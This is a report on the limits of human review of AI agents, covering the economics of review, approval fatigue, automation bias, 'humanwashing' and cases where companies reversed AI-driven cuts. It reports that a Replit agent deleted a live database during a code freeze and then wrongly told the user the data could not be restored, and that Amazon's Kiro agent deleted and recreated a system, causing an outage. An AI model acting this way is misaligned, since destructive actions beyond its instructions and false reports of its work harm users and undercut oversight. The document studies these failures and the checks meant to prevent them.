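A business case that promises a large enough gain in speed can leave too little time for human review, even if it never mentions review. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks, an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. Lijo calculates that an expert who reviews every output can therefore work at most about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI drafts instantly. OpenAI's announcement of the test said that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts, which is true of the models' working time alone. A manager who reads this and plans for work to go ten times faster has allowed about 40 minutes per task, less than half the time needed for review.

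Once an agent does the rest of the work, anyone asked to find further savings will also look first at review, whatever the vendor calls the product. The invoice firm's clerks used to enter the data and check it. Now they only check it, so the $20,000 a month the firm spends on review is most of its remaining labor cost for invoices.

### Checking only some of the work

A more cautious firm might check a random sample. If clerks review 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices, the cost falls to $2,000 a month, but they catch only 14 of the 200 errors. Review is then worth $2,200 a month after its cost, compared with $22,000 when the clerks check everything. The firm can still use the sample to estimate p. If clerks who catch 70% of errors make 14 corrections, the 1,000 invoices probably contained about 20 errors, a rate of 2%. A firm that stops checking won't find out if the agent gets worse.

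Firms can also send people only the cases that software flags as doubtful. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for food benefits in the United States. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target, depending on how reliably the AI flagged the errors it could detect. When people also did ordinary reviews of other cases, 25 to 27 reached it, because ordinary reviews can find errors that the AI never flagged. An invoice agent that selects which cases people review has the same weakness, since it may not detect its own mistakes.

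A firm also can't use a vendor's accuracy figure to work out how many cases people will have to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At the invoice firm's scale, that gap would be almost 1,000 invoices a month.

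### Automatic approval as a setting

Sometimes a user removes the review step with a click, by turning on what programmers call "YOLO mode", in which the agent carries out every action without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. Another 31 involved approval requests that didn't tell the user enough, such as a request to run a short command that didn't show what the script behind it would do. Because the paper examined only reports of problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

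The vendor can also change the default for many users at once. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second AI system checks each action in this mode and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Users can switch back, and large companies initially had to opt in. Many users had already stopped approving each action before the change, as a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

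An automated check is much better than none, but the person using the agent may not know what the check lets through. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant permission requests was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over. A finance director with such an agent can either have clerks approve each request or trust a standard that the vendor sets and may later change.

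### Moving the reviewers

Review can also shrink while the official process stays the same. If a clerk costs $30 an hour, then $2 pays for four minutes per invoice, and 10,000 invoices occupy about four clerks. Suppose the firm moves two of them to other work because the agent seems to be doing well. The process still requires a clerk to check every invoice, but the remaining clerks have only two minutes for each one.

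In Lijo's model, each extra minute of review cuts the chance of missing an error by the same proportion. If four minutes catch 70% of errors, two minutes catch about 45%. Each month, the firm saves $10,000 in clerks' time but loses about $15,000 more to errors. Nobody had to approve removing the review step, because it still exists on paper.

Software companies can count how many users turn on automatic approval, but budgets and staff rotas are rarely public, so there is much less evidence about planned cuts and reassignments. Most of that evidence comes from companies that later reversed these changes.

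### Approving without reading

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires, so keeping a person involved isn't enough to make an agent safe. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so the strength of its argument depends on the studies it cites.

The best-documented problem is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Before changing its default, Anthropic measured this by hiring 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50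 or more requests.

These figures probably make people look more careless than they are at work. The testers were using a test environment rather than their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that approval requests don't work. But low stakes don't explain the drop from 17% to 5% as easily, because the testers had just as little to lose early in the session as later.

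Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in normal use. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They seem to check much more carefully whether the agent has understood the job than whether it should run the next command.

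Programmers' own accounts are similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people are more likely to understate than exaggerate. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or gain wider access, which means many were saving their attention for the requests that mattered most.

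Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action. Others first wrote standing rules for actions such as spending money or deleting things, and then had to answer about 11 requests instead of 18. The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, a difference of 20 percentage points. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask me", and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, but it suggests that people approve things they shouldn't even when they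 aren't tired.

### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a different problem from fatigue. A biased clerk, unlike a tired one, looks at the invoice but reads it as matching what the agent has already written. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

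*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by an AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. If the invoice clerks did no better, the break-even error rate would be between 2% and 2.7%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that even physicians trained in the limits of AI followed a model's wrong advice.

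Showing reviewers more of an agent's work has had disappointing results so far. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people reading a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. The new display could be worse for a company than the old one, because it is easier to rely on a reviewer who is confident.

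Review becomes harder as the agent improves, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this by varying how common the targets were, and people missed a larger share when targets were rarer. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgments usually helps, but it didn't reduce the misses here because most of the group made the same mistake. The invoice agent's errors are even rarer, at 2%.

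Review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, describes a study of machine-transcribed medical notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers had good reason to stay alert because errors were so common. A company that measures its clerks' catch rate during a pilot, when the agent makes many mistakes, shouldn't expect the same rate after the agent improves.

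Some loss of attention is also reasonable. In Lijo's model, a person who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI gets better, and the share of finished tasks that still contain an error stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile. Up to that point, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate. A manager who sees clerks speeding up may be unable to tell whether they have judged the agent correctly or become bored.

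### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what is now called the irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in when it fails. Automation removes the routine work that kept them in practice and leaves them with the difficult cases.

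Invoice clerks' ability to catch errors would decline gradually. A clerk who has processed invoices for ten years knows that one supplier always delivers in two loads and that another often bills twice. A clerk hired after the agent arrived has only ever approved its entries. Both can carry out the firm's review step as written, but the new clerk may not recognize an entry that looks normal but is wrong.

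The most direct evidence that people lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors who had begun using AI routinely. Sánchez reports that in examinations done without AI, these doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

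A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before using AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. The trial is small and used a different measure from the earlier study, so it doesn't rule out some loss. Together, the two studies show that using AI for a period doesn't always damage skills, but they don't establish how often it does.

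Both studies also tested doctors who kept examining patients themselves while the AI pointed things out. A clerk who only approves an agent's work gets much less practice. The closest evidence for that situation comes from interviews with 17 software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which Passi co-wrote. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and often treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. Several found code harder to check because they hadn't written it. Others still read every line when the code would become part of a larger system. The interviews show how the developers explain their habits, but not how many errors they missed.

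Mitchell and colleagues expect approvals from tired reviewers to make later reviews less effective. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing confident summaries that discourage questions. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened with any agent.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned to judge search results. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize, often while its plan is still changing. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to take longer, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Programmers who reject 39% of plans may already be learning where their attention is most useful.

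### Humanwashing

A company can also reassure people with the word "human". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for language about human involvement that makes an AI system look as good as possible without revealing its problems. Its main example is the phrase "human in the loop".

"Human in the loop" originally described a person operating a machine at a distance, who received information from its sensors and sent back commands that changed what it did. But in everyday English, keeping someone "in the loop" means only telling them what is happening. A clerk who receives a daily list of completed payments is in the loop in the everyday sense but can't stop any of them. A customer who reads that the product has a "human in the loop" will probably assume that the clerk can stop a payment.

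A firm can also advertise a human in the loop however well or badly the review works. At an error rate of 2%, the invoice firm's agent makes 200 errors a month. If the clerks catch 70% of them, 60 go through, and if they catch 5%, 190 do.

Companies also have legal reasons to say that a person is involved. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may have fewer duties if a person plays some part in the decision. They don't count how many companies exaggerate the person's role, so it remains unknown how common humanwashing is.

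A vendor can overstate both what its software can do alone (agent-washing) and what a person adds (humanwashing), even for the same product. Its sales team can tell a firm's finance director that payments are "touchless", while the vendor writes on a form for the firm's risk department that a human is in the loop. Neither statement is strictly false if a clerk has access to a log and an off switch. The second statement may also weaken other checks, because an auditor who believes that clerks review every payment has less reason to examine the payments.

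### When a company should drop a review step

Some review steps are not worth the interruptions they cause, and the human weaknesses described above are a reason to remove these steps as well as a reason to fix them. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The people blocked only six that auto mode would have allowed, so having a person approve every command as well would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6% and interrupted users dozens of times per session. On these figures, Anthropic was right to stop asking people to approve every command, although it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

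Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A person can also make a good system's results worse, so a company can't assume that adding one always makes the result safer. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions and where the AI was better than the person. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors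 without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Feng and colleagues accept that a user who can't follow very complex information may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. These findings don't prove that a clerk who can only approve or reject a payment would do harm, since most of the studies let people change the answer.

Delay costs money too. Suppose review makes the invoice firm miss a 1% early-payment discount on a tenth of its invoices, and the average invoice is for $2,000. The lost discounts would add $2 to the cost of reviewing each invoice and double the break-even error rate to 1.9%. At a true error rate of 2%, the value of review would fall from $22,000 a month to $2,000.

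The strongest example of safely reducing human review comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. A Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, compared this practice with AI-supported reading. With AI support, the radiologists' workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that came to light between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, so the radiologists with AI support found more cancers without missing more.

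The invoice firm had much less evidence for its estimated error rate of 0.1%. It had counted only the wrong payments that someone happened to notice within a month, while its clerks were still correcting most of the others.

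## Deployments that were reversed after staff or checks were cut

Companies rarely publish how often their AI makes mistakes, or what they believed about it when they cut staff. A few have said publicly that they relied on AI too much and wanted more staff again. The best known are Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford, and none of them called its system an agent. In two other cases, at Replit and Amazon, real agents damaged live systems that they should not have been able to change on their own.

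| Company | What it called the software | Human work or check that was missing | What went wrong | What the company restored or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | AI assistant | Staff for many customer chats | "Lower quality", by its own account | A promise of human help and a small hiring pilot |
| Commonwealth Bank | Voice bot | 45 customer service jobs, due to go | Calls rose | The 45 jobs |
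| Ford | AI and automated quality systems | Enough attention from experienced engineers | Defects and recalls | 350 engineers, hired over three years |
| Replit | AI agent | A barrier between test data and live data | The agent deleted a live database | Automatic separation of the two |
| Amazon | Agentic coding tool | A second engineer's approval | A 13-hour interruption to one service | Mandatory peer review |

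### Klarna's hiring freeze

In December 2023, Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, stopped hiring anyone but engineers so that AI could replace some of its labor, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Its AI customer service assistant went live the following month, so Klarna had begun to shrink its workforce before it knew how well the assistant would work.

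On February 27, 2024, Klarna (2024) announced the first results from its AI assistant, which had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time human agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction matched that for human staff. OpenAI, which supplied the model, repeats these figures in its customer story *Klarna*. Both companies called the product an "AI assistant" and used "agents" for people.

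Klarna got the figure of 700 by converting a number of chats into a number of workers, but many readers took it to mean dismissals, as in Newswav's headline *Klarna's AI replaced 700 workers*. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that Klarna's own staff did shrink, from 5,000 to 3,800. The company had a policy of not replacing people who left, but a few thousand people at outside contractors were still answering customers.

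Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in February 2025 that AI could already do every job humans do. In May, he said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). In September, he told Reuters that Klarna "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs with AI. Klarna didn't publish figures on the drop in quality. The satisfaction score from 2024 may still have been right, because an average can stay high even when the few customers with complicated problems get poor service.

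Klarna restored much less human customer service than the headlines suggested. Siemiatkowski promised that customers could always reach a person, and Klarna began a pilot in which remote workers answer customers in "an Uber type of setup". Only two people had started by May 2025, Newswav reports, and Klarna meant the new workers to replace its contractors' staff rather than the AI. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) notes that Klarna had also expanded outsourcing while it turned to AI. Some of the "lower quality" may therefore have come from outsourcing. By September, the company had just over two dozen job openings.

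Meanwhile, the assistant took on more work. By early 2026, Klarna said it was doing the work of more than 850 full-time workers, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. In November 2026, the company announced another assistant, which can buy products for customers, book restaurants and handle returns (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna still calls this product an assistant, though many vendors would call it an agent.

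Klarna's accounts also suggest that AI saved less than its publicity implied. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, which studied the company's filing for its stock market listing, customer service and operations cost Klarna $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The cost had already fallen by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched, and it fell by another $37 million in the year after. The Information reported that Klarna, in the same filing, credited the assistant with saving $39 million in 2024. If that figure is right, the cost would have risen by $2 million that year without the assistant. This is possible because Klarna's business was growing, but the company would probably have made some of those savings anyway.

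Klarna didn't call the software an "agent," so the label can't explain the staff cuts. Siemiatkowski's high opinion of AI may have contributed, but EMARKETER notes that Klarna also wanted to cut costs before its stock market listing. The listing raised $1.37 billion in September 2025.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service workers because a new AI "voice bot" had reduced calls. The bank claimed that calls had fallen by 2,000 a week, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Work AI Handed Back*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that staff told the union calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and directing team leaders to answer the phones.

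The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't share its call figures. The bank withdrew the cuts in August. A spokesperson told Information Age, a magazine for Australian technology workers, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologized and let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving with a payment. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

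The union called the bank's claim "an outright lie", but both sides could have been right about the calls. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. To work out how many staff it needs, a company has to count the calls that still reach them rather than the calls the software handles.

Even if total calls had stayed level, 2,000 fewer calls a week for staff wouldn't obviously have justified cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week in total, so each call would have had to take about 51 minutes of staff time. The bank may have expected the bot to handle many more calls later, but in that case it based the cuts on savings it hadn't yet made.

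An exaggerated name probably did not cause this mistake. "Voice bot" is a modest description, and the bank's managers had their own call records, which would have been more informative than any brochure. The union blamed cost-cutting and accused the bank of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation". It had some evidence for this, because Information Age had reported that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India months after dismissing hundreds of workers in Australia.

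The bank still cut jobs elsewhere after the reversal. Sadler (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* that the union counts more than 1,000 jobs cut in 2026, including over 172 technology roles in cuts announced in September. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected have moved into other roles. It described the September cuts as "structural and operational" changes, so they can't simply be counted as jobs lost to AI.

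### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford said it had hired 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", to deal with its long-running quality problems. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Both quotes come from SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*.

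Illingworth writes that Ford let its veteran engineers go and brought 350 of them back to work on quality that June. But Ford says it hired the 350 over three years, and that some came from suppliers rather than from its former staff. Poon said Ford hadn't paid enough attention to its most experienced engineers, but didn't say it had dismissed them because of AI.

The engineers train younger staff, reprogram the AI tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. In effect, Ford strengthened a review step that depends on experience. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality, up from tenth the year before.

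That survey covers only the first three months of ownership, so it can't show whether the cars will last. Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America and expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. Galhotra says recalls lag behind improvements in quality, which is reasonable because many recalled cars were designed years earlier. But the claim that the engineers caused the improvement comes from Ford itself, which changed its culture, staff and tools at the same time and so can't easily tell which change worked.

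Ford also kept a lot of automation. One of its AI systems uses ordinary smartphones to inspect hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line. It runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. When it finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it before the part moves on.

Ford relied too heavily on software in its quality systems, although nobody sold those systems as agents. This shows that a company can make the mistake without the word "agent". But Poon's explanation suggests that Ford had too much faith in "artificial intelligence", and that term may have had a similar effect. The case is evidence against blaming the newer word in particular, but impressive terms may still make companies careless.

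### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted the live database of the app he was building, which held business executives' contact details. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", a period in which nothing was supposed to change. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

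Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The main missing safeguard was a barrier between the development database, where mistakes do no harm, and the one real users depend on. The freeze was also only an instruction the agent could fail to follow, not a limit on its access. Replit began separating the two databases automatically, improved its system for undoing changes, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports.

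The product came without the safeguard, so nobody had cut a job or removed a review step. "Agent" was also an accurate name for software that could plan and carry out changes on its own, so the name could only have misled people about its reliability. Fast Company's report on the incident, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, warned that people who program by instructing AI might "overestimate or misunderstand" what these agents can do.

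That risk is real, but after nine days of using the tool, Lemkin had more than its name to judge it by. A professional developer would normally keep test data and live data apart, whatever the tool was called. Many of Replit's customers aren't professional developers and may not know to do this, so it made sense for Replit to build the separation into its product.

### Kiro and the missing second approval

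Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*).

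A second person would normally have approved a change like this at AWS. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that engineer, and that nobody had required a second approval in this case. One senior employee called the failures "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error", in the form of a role whose access permissions had been set wrongly. It said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had contacted it about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It nevertheless made peer review compulsory for access to live systems. The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but both suggest that the safeguard needed was a second person's approval.

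Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The distinction is weak because an agent's permissions largely determine its autonomy. On Feng and colleagues' scale, letting an agent act without asking first reduces the user's role from approver to observer.

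Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it published no rates. The newspaper reported a second incident involving an AI tool. Amazon acknowledged it to the newspaper but said the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public reply, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

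Pressure from management is a better explanation than misleading marketing, because Amazon makes Kiro and its engineers are among the people least likely to have been fooled by the marketing. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. A target like this rewards engineers for using the tool but not for checking its work, although nobody has shown that it influenced the engineer in December.

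Four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026 are harder to interpret. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before staff met to discuss it.

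Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that an engineering team's mistake had caused it. If an engineer acted on the agent's bad advice, human review was in place and still failed. Amazon responded by deliberately slowing down critical changes, which it called "controlled friction." It denied reports that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted work (Fortune, 2026). Amazon was also laying off staff at the time, so having fewer experienced people may have contributed to the incidents.

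### Deployments that kept their autonomy

Other companies have automated a large share of their customer service without announcing any reversal. Lunar, a Nordic digital bank, told a Swedish news site in June 2026 that 80% of its customer sessions end without a human employee (Andersen, 2026, *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*). Customers give the top rating in 70% of those sessions, which the bank's technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says is a higher share than when people answered everything. These figures come from the bank's own measurements.

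The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the sessions it finishes alone are likely to be the easier ones. If people used to earn the top rating in 72% of the sessions that the AI now finishes alone and in 37% of the rest, their overall score would have been 65%. The AI's 70% would be higher, even though people did slightly better on the sessions it now finishes.

Still, a bank that gets nearly the same ratings at a much lower cost has made a good decision. Lunar also kept people for 20% of sessions, so a customer with an unusual problem can still get help. Letting the AI handle the other 80% alone is easier to justify than it would be if Lunar had closed its service department.

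IBM is sometimes listed among companies that changed their minds about AI. Information Age reports that it rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources department. But IBM's internal HR software, AskHR, now answers 94% of employees' questions without passing them to a person, according to an IBM case study cited by Illingworth. That figure includes wrong answers that nobody questioned, so it doesn't measure accuracy. In February 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that people say AI can do. This isn't evidence that AskHR failed, because a company can hire more people while keeping a successful system.

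### Surveys of rehiring and regret

Surveys can show whether the famous cases are typical, but the firms that publish them often benefit from a particular result. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a recruitment company. About 29% of their companies had rehired people for exactly the roles they had eliminated, including 44% in finance, 35% in human resources and 32% in technology. Illingworth instead reports that 32% of all US hiring managers had rehired for a role they cut because of AI.

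Which companies the percentage covers matters more than the three-point difference between the two reports. If it covers all the companies, AI-related cuts must be very common. If it covers only those that had already cut roles because of AI, far fewer companies have reversed those cuts. Robert Half also earns money when companies hire, so it benefits from the message that AI can't replace people.

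In the survey, 38% of the managers had underestimated the need for human quality control. About 40% said that AI couldn't replace knowledge of how their organization works, and 35% were disappointed by the gains in productivity. These answers fit G2's finding that most buyers of agents needed more human oversight than they had expected. But a manager can underestimate the need for quality control without having removed any, so the 38% doesn't measure premature autonomy.

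Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, found in April 2025 that 39% of business leaders had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% admitted that they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies, Illingworth reports. That is about 21% of all the leaders. "Wrong decisions" could mean that a company cut too many people, cut the wrong ones or handled the process badly.

Cuts may be less common in customer service than the famous cases suggest. In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI. TechSpot reports that Gartner later predicted half of the companies that had made such cuts would refill the jobs by 2027, often under new job titles. It also reports that Forrester, another advisory firm, predicted companies would quietly reverse about half of all layoffs blamed on AI. Like Gartner's forecast that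 companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects, these predictions don't show what companies have done.

Forrester also expected many companies to hire cheaper workers abroad. Such a company could report that people were doing the work again, even though the original employees never got their jobs back. A study of 2.4 million workers at 142 companies measured actual rehiring rather than opinions. It found a steady rise in the rehiring of former employees, but people leave and return for many reasons unrelated to AI.

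None of these figures separates products called agents from other AI. To test the label's effect, a survey would have to ask companies what the product was called when they bought it, what they expected it to do on its own, and whether they had planned the job cuts before the purchase. The answers might still be unreliable, because managers who regret a decision may prefer to blame the vendor.

### Labor costs and weak management

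The wish to save on wages explains many of these decisions at least as well as any label. Since September 2025, Australia's four largest banks have cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs, according to *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (Nicholas, 2026). ANZ alone shed 3,500 employees in the year to September 2026, while its profit rose by 23%. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee that questioned the banks' leaders in November, accused the banks of moving the work abroad. If a bank gives a job to a lower-paid worker in another country, AI isn't the main reason for the cut, even if the bank mentions AI when announcing it.

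In such cases, the label may only make an earlier management decision sound more acceptable. The union made this kind of accusation against Commonwealth Bank, but the bank's apology and the union's evidence about call volumes do not show what the bank's managers privately believed.

Weak management explains some of the details better than the wish to save money does. A bank that wanted to save money still had no reason to cut staff who were working overtime. Klarna could have waited a few months for its assistant's results before freezing hiring, and Amazon could have restricted Kiro's access without giving up the agent. None of these companies has published the figures needed for a break-even calculation. Better management would have avoided these mistakes whatever the software was called, but careless managers are also the most likely to believe a vendor's exaggerated claims.

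Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford, which cut or neglected human work, are the best evidence against blaming the word "agent". Klarna bought an "assistant" and Commonwealth Bank introduced a "voice bot", and both still decided they needed fewer people. But Klarna froze hiring in 2023, before most vendors had adopted the "agent" label, and Ford's problems also go back several years. These cases show that companies have cut too deeply without the label, but they don't rule out that it influences companies that buy "agents" now.

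### Which reversals become public

The public cases are also a poor sample of what companies do, because they are the ones somebody wanted to make public. Ford told its story in the week it topped a quality ranking, and Klarna told part of its story just before selling shares. A union publicized the Commonwealth Bank case, employees described the Kiro incident to a newspaper, and Lemkin posted about Replit online.

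Most companies have no such reason to speak publicly. A finance department doesn't issue a press release when it rehires two clerks or when its agent pays invoices correctly for a year. The 45 jobs that Commonwealth Bank restored equal less than 1% of the 6,000 that the big banks have since cut or plan to cut, but nobody knows how many of the 6,000 the banks will turn out to need. The banks' announcements can't answer this, because a bank can leave a job unfilled even while its remaining staff make more mistakes.

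The missing cases could therefore make reversals look either more or less common than they are. In the United States, a company that restores a review step in its accounts department doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas carmakers have to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems to a federal regulator.

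## What "self-driving" branding did to drivers and regulators

Researchers have tested the names of driver-assistance systems in surveys and on real roads, and US regulators collect reports of crashes involving these systems. Cars therefore provide the best evidence on whether a name can make people supervise a machine less carefully.

Most of the disputed systems are Level 2 driving automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The levels come from a scale by SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 1, the car can either steer or control its speed, but not both. At Level 3, it drives itself in limited conditions, and the person behind the wheel must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no help within set limits, such as one city, so the driver's seat can be empty. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere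 in any conditions.

Supervising a car with Level 2 automation is harder than approving an invoice agent's payments. The agent stops and waits for approval, so a clerk can take a minute to decide, but a car drifting towards a barrier keeps moving, and the driver may have two seconds to notice and correct it.

### From an advertisement to an inattentive driver

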